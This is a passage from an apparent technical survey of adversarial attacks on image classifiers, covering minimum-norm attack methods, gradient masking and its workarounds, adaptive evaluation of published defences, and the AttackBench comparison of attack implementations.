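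Both projections account for the box exactly, while DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. In the earlier case where the second pixel started at 0.95, FAB's ℓ1 projection would raise that pixel to 1 and darken the first by 0.1 in a single step. At the end of a run, FAB uses three forward passes to search for the point where the line between its best image and the original crosses the decision boundary.

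FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change its path, because the logit gap and its gradient grow together. However, it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because it needs the gradient of every logit, as DeepFool does, though Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, Pintor and colleagues measured 84 milliseconds per query for FAB under ℓ2 and 25 for FMN. The targeted version in AutoAttack avoids this problem by considering one wrong class at a time.

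### Letting the weight adjust itself

Another way to avoid the binary search is to keep a weight like c but update it during the run. Such a weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The problem is to minimise a distance D(δ) subject to g(δ) ≤ 0, where g is positive as long as the classifier is right, and its Lagrangian is D(δ) + λg(δ). If λ is too small, the search ends with g above 0, and the size of this violation shows how much to raise λ.

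An augmented Lagrangian method adds a term that grows with the square of the violation. In its textbook form, it alternates between two steps:

1. Minimise D(δ) + max(0, λ + ρg(δ))² / (2ρ) over δ.
2. Set λ ← max(0, λ + ρg(δ)).

The constant ρ sets how strongly violations are penalized. In the linear example, D is s² and g is 0.5 − 5s. With ρ = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the first four rounds give lengths of 0.056, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.096. As the rounds continue, λ rises towards 0.04, the threshold for c in the Carlini–Wagner objective, so the method finds this value without trying a range of constants.

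*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the textbook version requires too much computation to be competitive, because step 1 is a complete optimization. Its attack, ALMA, instead updates δ and λ together in every iteration. It smooths λ with a moving average and adapts the learning rate to the distance. The distance can be any differentiable function, so ALMA works with ℓ1, ℓ2 and several measures of visual difference.

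*PDPGD* (2021) treats the Lagrangian as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to make the Lagrangian smaller, and the other changes the multiplier to make it larger. In the simplest version, both move at every step:

δ ← δ − α∇(D(δ) + λg(δ)), λ ← max(0, λ + βg(δ)).

The multiplier rises while the classifier is right and falls while it is wrong. In the linear example, the perturbation and the multiplier both stop changing only when the perturbation has length 0.1 and λ = 0.04. In a deep network the problem is not convex, so the search may settle on a perturbation that is not the smallest.

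Taking a gradient step on D causes the same problem under ℓ∞ that Carlini and Wagner had, and it doesn't work under ℓ0 because the gradient is zero wherever it is defined. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) therefore takes a gradient step on the g term only, to get a trial perturbation v. A proximal step then finds the perturbation u that minimises ½‖u − v‖₂² + μ‖u‖p. This u is close to v but has a smaller norm, and for these norms it can be computed without a gradient. The table shows the results of applying the standard proximal steps to v = (0.10, −0.06, 0.01).

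| Norm | What the proximal step does | μ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | moves every entry towards 0 by μ, stopping at 0 | 0.02 | (0.08, −0.04, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | cuts the largest entries to a common level, removing μ in total | 0.02 | (0.08, −0.06, 0.01) |
| ℓ0 | sets entries smaller than √(2μ) to 0 and keeps the rest | 0.001 | (0.10, −0.06, 0) |

For ℓ0, Scionis and colleagues replaced this last step with a smoother one, which gave sparser perturbations. The version for ℓ2, called PDGD, doesn't need a proximal step. PDGD received 6,100 of the 12,000 queries in their combination of ℓ2 attacks, more than any other attack.

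### A smooth count of changed values

*σ-zero* (2024) deals with ℓ0 differently, by replacing the count with a smooth function that has a gradient:

ℓ̂0(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ > 0.

An entry of 0 adds nothing to the sum, and an entry much larger than √σ adds almost 1. With σ = 0.001, entries of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 add 0.996, 0.714 and 0.024, so the total is 1.73, while the true count is 3. With σ = 0.000001, the total is 2.96. A smaller σ gives a more accurate count, but it also makes the function nearly flat except very close to 0, so its gradient barely moves most entries toward 0.

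The slope also differs from that of the other norms. With σ = 0.001, it is about 9.5 for the change of 0.005 and 0.016 for the change of 0.5. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes towards 0 and leaves large ones almost untouched, which suits a search for perturbations that change few values. Under ℓ2, gradient descent reduces the largest changes most, which spreads the perturbation over many pixels.

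σ-zero alternates between two aims. While the model is right, the search lowers the loss until it finds an error, and then it lowers the smooth count until the error disappears. Like the Carlini–Wagner penalty, the loss stops mattering once the model is wrong, but here no binary search over c surrounds the run. Descent alone rarely makes an entry exactly 0, and ℓ0 counts even a change of 0.0001 in full. Any search with a smooth count therefore has to set the tiny entries to 0 and check that the model still gets the image wrong.

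## How to tell that a search has failed

Robust accuracy can be high because the model is robust or because the search failed. Researchers learned to tell these cases apart mostly by testing defences, which are changes to a model or its training intended to make it more robust. Many defences looked strong until someone ran a better search.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

The best-known cause of a failed search is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding errors even though there are errors close to the original image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking and a way around each.

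Gradients are called shattered when they don't exist or are wrong, often because part of the model rounds its input. Suppose a one-pixel model rounds s, the change in the pixel, to the nearest multiple of 0.04, then uses the rounded value to compute the score 0.5 − 5s. A change of 0.11 is rounded to 0.12, so the score becomes −0.1 and the model's answer is wrong. But the rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient at the start is zero and the search never moves. Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding in the forward pass but treat it in the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged. The gradient is then −5, which correctly indicates that increasing s lowers the score. They call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It suits any component whose output stays close to its input, such as JPEG compression, though the search may need more steps because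 the gradient is only approximate.

Stochastic gradients come from models that include randomness. Suppose the average slope is −5, but the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 20. A single gradient then has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the standard deviation to 2, so the average has the wrong sign about 0.6% of the time. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

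Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left. One remedy is to write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and to search over z. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the loop.

Masking can also occur without any such component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two networks after training on voting data. The networks were often so confident that their probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0, the same problem that stalled PGD on the ResNet-18 with large logits.

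### Other ways to miss an error

A search can also stop too soon. The designers of one ensemble defence tested it with ten PGD steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031, so a search starting at the original image could not reach the edge of the permitted region. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated that test in *Indicators of Attack Failure* and measured 48% robust accuracy, which fell to 0% when they used 100 steps.

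The loss may be unsuitable even if the search maximizes it perfectly. One defence adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits shift in an unusual way. It detects images made by PGD, which pushes the model towards extreme confidence, and by minimum-norm attacks, which stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) instead searched for a perturbation that gives the image the same logits as an ordinary picture of another class. The detection rate fell from the 71.4% claimed by the defence's designers to 17% with this loss, and to 0% when the search also averaged over the noise. The model misclassified every image in both cases.

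Some attacks find a misclassified image but keep searching and return a later one that the model classifies correctly. Several attack libraries have had this error. Other searches fail because the function they use leaves out part of the defence. In one test of a defence against ℓ0 perturbations, the attack was run on an ordinary classifier, and the resulting images were cleaned with the defence's compression step and classified again. The claimed accuracy on MNIST was more than 75% with up to 55 changed pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack on the compression step and the classifier together, the median perturbation changed 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

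### Checks that a working search must pass

Carlini and colleagues recommend checks based on facts that hold for every model. If a result contradicts one of these facts, the search has failed.

With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every image, because it could replace the image with a picture of another class. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. The model must then give them all the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%.

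A defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this budget. Its designers took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, even though the 40% figure was impossibly high. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a series of sigmoid, logarithm and softmax operations that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary operations and switched to the logit difference, which cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Trying all nine wrong classes from five random starts each, and keeping any successful image found along the way, cut it to below 5%.

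If a larger budget makes an attack less successful, the search has failed, because the larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does. This happened with FGSM on the curved one-pixel model. "Busting the Paper Ballot" describes the same symptom in APGD on a third network.

An iterated attack should beat a single-step attack, since it can take the same first step and then correct it. If the iterated attack does worse, it is probably stuck or using an unsuitable step size.

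Gradient attacks should also beat attacks that use only the model's outputs. An attacker who can read the weights can also ignore them, so access to them cannot weaken the best possible attack. Random search is an especially useful comparison because random noise is a very inefficient way to change a score in many dimensions. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples for each of about a hundred images. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the weaker attack succeeded.

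Finally, doubling the steps should change the result very little. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. This test can miss a failure, as in the earlier example where PGD jumps between two points forever and doubling the steps would not help.

Passing all the checks therefore doesn't establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it mechanically.

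### Automatic indicators

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into six measurements that a program can make, and matched each to a fix.

| Indicator | When it is raised | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average | EOT |
| Silent success | the last image is classified correctly, but an earlier one was not | return the best image |
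| Incomplete search | the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | more or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | the perturbation works on a stand-in model but not on the real one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Failed unlimited attack | the search finds no error even without a budget | change the loss |

For the unstable-loss indicator, they compare the loss at the image, L₀, with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within 0.001 of it:

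V = the average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, capped at 1.

V was about 0.41 and 1.00 for two models with noisy gradients and at most about 0.03 for the others, so the threshold of 0.1 easily separates the two groups.

The incomplete-search indicator uses the best loss found so far. If this loss falls from 2.00 to 0.56 in the first 90 steps and to 0.50 in the last ten, the last ten steps account for 0.06 / 1.50 = 4% of the improvement, which is enough to raise the indicator. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole search, so any improvement raises it.

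Evaluators check the first two indicators on a few images before the main attack, because the full run would be wasted if the gradients were masked. After the attack, they check the next three indicators, fix any problems they find, and run the attack again. If it still fails for no known reason, they run the unlimited attack on a few images.

Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences with 100 test images each. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

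| Defence | Indicators in the original test | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradient, unlimited attack | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable loss, silent success, incomplete search, unlimited attack | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | unstable loss, silent success, incomplete search | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
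| Diverse ensemble | incomplete search, unlimited attack | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | incomplete search, unlimited attack | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with a misleading output layer | unavailable gradient, failed transfer | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete search, unlimited attack | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Running both versions of APGD and keeping the lower robust accuracy would have revealed almost all of the weakness in four of the seven defences. It would still have overestimated the robust accuracy of the other three by 12 to 50 percentage points. As a control, the researchers ran PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy was 0% for the first and 48% for the second, and neither run triggered any of the indicators.

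Pintor and colleagues then used APGD to test six more models with published claims of robustness. The unlimited attack failed on two to five of ten images for five models and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures do reveal a flaw in the search, but that flaw may affect only large perturbations, and the paper reports no better attack that lowers these models' accuracy at 8/255.

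### Adaptive evaluation

Fixes for failed transfers and bad losses are hard to automate because they depend on how the defence works. An evaluator therefore has to design the test around the defence, which is called adaptive evaluation. The defence's designers first state a claim that a test could refute, such as 60% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 with white-box access. The evaluator then looks for reasons why existing attacks might fail on this model and changes the search to address them. The test has to use the norm and budget in the claim, since a larger perturbation would not refute it.

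Athalye and colleagues applied this approach to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. They chose defences whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table shows four whose designers gave a comparable figure.

| Defence | What it does before classifying | Form of masking | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy on retesting |
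|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches | shattered, partly stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards more probable ones | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

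The designers of the random resizing defense had dismissed a search over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such a search using expectation over transformation (EOT), and counted a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%. The original results already included a sign that the white-box search had failed, because perturbations made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did. BPDA lowered it to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the designers had used a weak search in training. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims.

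By 2020, almost all new defences came with some form of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

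The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the logits along a random direction and saw them jump when the image changed by less than 0.1%, so the gradient described only a tiny region. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps. With this attack, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

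Another defence, a generative classifier, combines three networks, four scores, randomness and a detector. Trying a few thousand random perturbations brought its MNIST accuracy below 50%. This happened because the classifier was so noisy that it got even unaltered digits wrong 5% to 10% of the time, not for the reason the random-search check would suggest. Only one of the four scores mattered, and PGD on that score alone brought accuracy below 5%.

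Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A test can look convincing and still fail, as happened with "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, using several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax rescales the layers' logits and takes the third-highest value for each class. The paper reported high accuracy under AutoAttack. It also showed that an unlimited attack starting from a blank picture and aiming for "cat" produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

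In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack code by retraining the model's last layer so that every image had a known adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images. When they plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the randomness fixed. So the gradients could be useful for searching over large distances but still be misleading close to the image.

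They then strengthened the attack one step at a time. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, searching on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
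| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and the logit difference | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Taking the better of this attack and an adapted APGD for each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%. The biggest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from searching on the copy without CrossMax, a stand-in that helped in this case because it was nearly identical to the real model and had better gradients. Zhang and colleagues used the designers' public training code, so the results don't cover the larger, adversarially trained versions that the designers described but did not release.

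An earlier version of the re-evaluation exaggerated the defence's weakness. It ran several attack stages in sequence and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the perturbed images and check them with a program separate from the search.

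### Purification in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work concerns purification, which cleans an image before classifying it. DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works in dozens of steps. Storing every step for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure's designers approximated the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this because the approximation depends on a numerical solver. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients, averaged them over the randomness and found DiffPure weaker than first claimed. *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 as between 42.2% and 49.0%, depending on how much noise it adds.

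Even later evaluations may not have settled how robust purification defences are. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work on the DiffBreak attack that found and corrected incorrect gradients in purification systems. *TARO* (2026) ran a version of DiffBreak on CIFAR-10 against two purification defences, one of them a variant of DiffPure, and the accuracy of both under attack fell to 0.0%. That version spreads smooth changes across the image and limits them with a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓp norm, so the result exposes a serious weakness but does not refute a claim about ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255.

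A defence's claim of robustness can also hold up under an adaptive test. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that purify images by compressing them. One model, Hyperprior, did well when the search used gradients computed through the compressor, but its accuracy fell sharply under approximate gradients and under attacks that use no gradients. Models that rebuild more realistic pictures lost only a little accuracy in the same tests. But at a budget of 16/255, an approximate gradient sometimes beat the exact one even on these models, which suggests that some gradient masking remains.

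## Comparing attacks on equal terms

Researchers who publish a new attack usually run their own comparisons with older attacks, and the new attack usually performs better. Cinà and colleagues describe several ways these comparisons mislead.

Papers test attacks on different models and report different measures. They usually give the success rate at one ε for a fixed-budget attack and the mean or median distance for a minimum-norm attack. Neither figure shows how close the attack came to the smallest possible perturbation, and readers can't compare the two directly. The median is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images, so an attack that fails on 40% of images because of a coding error can still have a fairly low median.

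Many papers also run the older attack from a software library whose developers rewrote it without checking the result against the original code.

Finally, the attacks need different amounts of computation even when they run for the same number of iterations. A hundred iterations take 200 queries with PGD, 1,000 with PGD from five random starts, and 1,100 with DeepFool on CIFAR-10 if it computes the gradients of all ten logits at each iteration.

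An earlier benchmark, DeepSec, ran 16 attacks on 13 models, but it used only one fixed budget, and its code drew heavy criticism for errors.

### Scoring the whole curve

Every attack produces a robustness–perturbation curve, and a stronger attack produces a lower one. The area under the curve therefore sums up an attack's strength over all budgets up to a limit ε₀:

area(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀.

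Areas from different models are hard to compare, because the models differ in clean accuracy and in how large a perturbation they withstand. Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with the attack frontier. For each image, the frontier keeps the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. They set ε₀ to the budget at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero, which is the frontier distance of the image that is hardest to attack. The score, attack optimality, is

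optimality(a) = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area(a)) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area(frontier)),

where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy. The product ρ(0)·ε₀ is the area that remains if an attack finds nothing, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. (The AttackBench paper prints ρ(ε₀) in this formula, but its text describes the clean accuracy, and Scionis and colleagues print ρ(0).)

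Suppose two attacks run on three images that the model classifies correctly.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Median | Area up to 0.8 | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.90 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.90 |
| Frontier | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.467 | 1 |

Here ε₀ is 0.8. Each image adds a third of its distance to the area, and distances above 0.8 count as 0.8, so A's area is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5. Its optimality is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.467) = 0.90. B has the lower median, but the two attacks tie on optimality because A's lead of 0.1 on the first image cancels B's lead of 0.1 on the second.

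B's better result on the third image does not raise its score, because the integral stops at 0.8. A would have the same score if it had failed on that image completely. But the hardest image does affect the scale. If B had needed a distance of 4.0 for it and A 4.5, both attacks would score about 0.99, even with the same results on the other two images. A high score can therefore be partly due to a few very robust images.

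An attack's overall score is its average optimality over all the models. The scores below are percentages.

### How AttackBench runs an attack

The 102 implementations in the benchmark come from six public libraries and the original authors' code. The five CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network, one with a proven robustness guarantee, two adversarially trained in different ways, and one with the k-winners-take-all defence, which masks gradients. The four ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 implementations on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 35 of them on 5,000 ImageNet images. Counting one run per implementation on each model, that makes 650 runs, although the paper gives a total of 815.

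Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 iterations of one forward and one backward pass. AttackBench enforces this limit without changing the attack's code by running the model inside a wrapper that counts the passes for each image. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running without an error but makes no further progress. The wrapper also stores the best adversarial image it has seen, so an attack isn't penalized if its own code returns a worse one.

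To return a distance, a fixed-budget attack needs a search over ε. AttackBench runs the attack about ten times per image, starting from ε = 1 under ℓ2. The search halves ε after a success and doubles it after a failure until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, then repeatedly tries the midpoint. If the smallest budget at which the attack works is 0.3, the runs at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 place it between 0.25 and 0.5, and seven more runs narrow the gap to 0.002. Each run gets only about a tenth of the queries, which leaves APGD with about 100 iterations per run.

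### Early attacks against later ones

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five models. "Success" is the share of images misclassified with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

| Norm | Attack | Implementation | Success | Queries per image | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | DDN | Foolbox, or AdvLib's "DDN-NQ" | 100% | 1,996 | 92.9 |
| ℓ2 | APGD | original code | 100% | 1,530 | 92.9 |
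| ℓ2 | DeepFool | Foolbox | 98.6% | 511 | 40.6 |
| ℓ2 | single gradient step | CleverHans | 97.6% | 61 | 37.9 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD | original code | 100% | 1,213 | 97.6 |
| ℓ∞ | basic iterative method | Foolbox | 99.9% | 1,988 | 94.6 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | the same in five libraries | 97.6% | 60 | 62.9 |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool | Foolbox | 98.3% | 257 | 46.8 |

AdvLib also has a plain version of DDN, which averages only 88.5. "NQ" probably stands for "no quantization", which would mean that the NQ version skips the rounding to 256 levels described in the section on minimum-norm attacks.

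Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries, but the early attacks used far fewer. A single gradient step cannot use more, even with a search over ε for each image, and DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. The scores therefore measure how close each attack comes within 2,000 queries and do not account for speed.

DeepFool's scores also vary widely between models, which its average doesn't show. Under ℓ2, DeepFool scored 67.2 and DDN 98.0 on the undefended network, 27.1 and 97.9 on one of the adversarially trained models, and 0.9 and 83.2 on the k-winners-take-all model. An evaluator who relied on DeepFool would overestimate the robustness of the defended models most.

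Under ℓ∞, most of the improvement came from repeating the sign step. The basic iterative method of 2016 scores 94.6, and the automatic step sizes and new losses introduced since then add only three points. That difference can still matter when a defence's claimed advantage is the same size.

In the conference version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues report that the best attacks on ImageNet were σ-zero under ℓ0 (99.8), APGD under ℓ1 (98.0), DDN under ℓ2 (98.6) and targeted APGD under ℓ∞ (99.2). They left out some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 and published only the top five attacks for each norm, so they give no comparable ImageNet figures for DeepFool or FGSM.

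The query limit put the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage. Most implementations run 10,000 steps by default for each value of the constant c, but Cinà and colleagues limited the steps and the search over c to 2,000 queries in total. Under ℓ2, the average score ranged from about 65 with TorchAttacks to about 82 with AdvLib. On the undefended network, three of the five implementations still scored between 95 and 96, within about three points of DDN. The low averages come mainly from the defended models. They don't show how the attack performs with the hundreds of thousands of queries its designers used.

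Ranking attacks by effectiveness also gives a different order from ranking them by running time. On ImageNet under ℓ1, APGD scored 98.0 and PDPGD 97.3, but APGD took three times as long. VFGA, a fast ℓ0 attack that stops early, scored 80.2 on CIFAR-10 with about 400 queries per image, but on ImageNet it succeeded on only 63.6% of the images.

### What the best attacks have in common

Nearly all the top attacks normalize or project the gradient, so their step length does not depend on the scale of the loss. The first-place attacks for each norm also change their step size during the run, either on a fixed schedule or when progress stalls. Only a few of the top attacks use Adam or momentum.

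These patterns come from comparing finished attacks. Cinà and colleagues didn't switch individual features on and off within one attack, so the benchmark can't show how much each feature contributes. The basic iterative method's high ℓ∞ score suggests that a changing step size matters less than normalization for ℓ∞ attacks.

Some members of the AttackBench team designed attacks that ranked first in the benchmark. Rony is the first author of DDN, and Cinà is the first author of σ-zero. This is a mild form of the problem the benchmark addresses, but the common query limit, default settings and public code leave less room for favouritism than a private comparison does. APGD, which other researchers designed, ties with DDN under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10.

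### One attack, several implementations

Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9 with the original code and 25.6 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). ART uses five random starts by default, while the original uses one. Under the query limit, the extra starts use up the queries at the first few values of ε, so the search never tries smaller ones. The low score therefore doesn't prove that ART's version would fail at a single ε with enough queries. But an evaluator who used it to plot robustness over a range of ε would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

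The basic iterative method shows a similar gap under ℓ2, averaging about 88 in Foolbox and 22.6 in ART. In some libraries, FAB and Carlini–Wagner waste queries because they compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. Taking the gradient of the difference gives the same result with one backward pass instead of two.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9 under ℓ2 and 97.0 under ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original runs used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's used the difference-of-logits ratio. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ the original code with cross-entropy scored 97.5, slightly more than AdvLib's version.

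Other implementations don't finish at all. The paper announces five programming errors and describes three:

- The original code for an attack that follows the decision boundary crashes unless all its starting images are misclassified.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool fails on a batch of images if one of them has a label equal to the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during its projection step.

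Only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch, which an efficient search over ε requires.

One result in the appendix contradicts the definition of the score. TorchAttacks' APGD made a single forward pass per image and stopped. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network it "succeeded" on 5.2% of the images, the share the network gets wrong without any attack. Its optimality should therefore be 0, but the tables list about 66. Cinà and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy, which makes the scores of implementations with low success rates unreliable. The early attacks in the table above succeeded on more than 97% of the images, so the problem should affect them little. When the researchers ran ℓ∞ attacks on one image at a time instead of in batches, the same TorchAttacks code was among the best, with a score of about 98.5.

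The AttackBench project page suggests that such errors may have inflated published results and could require a complete re-evaluation of the field. The benchmark makes this plausible, but it did not repeat the published evaluations, so the extent of any inflation is unknown.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarize the benchmark without new experiments. They add that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and that a certificate that relies on a weak attack could be invalid. They advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before using it. Their summary mistakenly credits the 90.9 for ℓ1 APGD to AdvLib. The benchmark gives that score for the original code, and AdvLib's version averages about 81.

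### Choosing attacks that complement each other

No attack in AttackBench matched the frontier on every model, so a combination of attacks should do better than any single one. In "Adversarial Frontiers", Scionis and colleagues ask how to divide a limited number of queries among several attacks.

The pool consists of seven minimum-norm attacks, and each norm uses those that support it. An attack can make one ordinary run and nine targeted runs, and most can also restart from five random points. Each run can have up to 1,000 queries. A greedy procedure divides a fixed total of queries among the runs, starting with none allocated. At each step, it considers every way of giving one run more queries, in multiples of 100, and picks the option that raises the average optimality most per added query. It repeats this until it reaches the total. If one option adds 2 points for 400 queries and another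 adds 3 points for 1,000, it picks the first.

Scionis and colleagues recorded the combination at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue later without losing work.

The comparison used 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The allocations were chosen using 17 of the models and tested on the other 13. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the allocations were not specific to the models used to choose them.

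Under ℓ2, the combinations do not include DDN, although it shared first place in AttackBench. The procedure instead gave 1,000 queries to ALMA, whose average ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench was only about 76. ALMA did badly on three of the five models but found some of the smallest perturbations on the other two. An attack improves a combination on the images where it finds smaller perturbations than the other attacks, so a strong attack adds little if it finds nearly the same perturbations as they do.

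Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised average optimality on the 13 test models only slightly, from 97.8 to 98.9 under ℓ1, from 98.8 to 99.6 under ℓ2 and from 99.3 to 99.6 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the largest combination scored between 98.1 and 99.8 on each test model.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, so a single run doesn't produce a curve of accuracy against budget that can be scored. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, this interpolation makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. They also compared robust accuracy at the usual budgets, which requires no interpolation.

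The table shows on how many of the 13 test models the combination matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 | Usual budget: 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The evidence for the new method is strongest under ℓ2. With 12,000 queries, the combination lowered robust accuracy at the usual budget by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. Under ℓ1 the advantage was 0.6 points, and reaching it took many queries.

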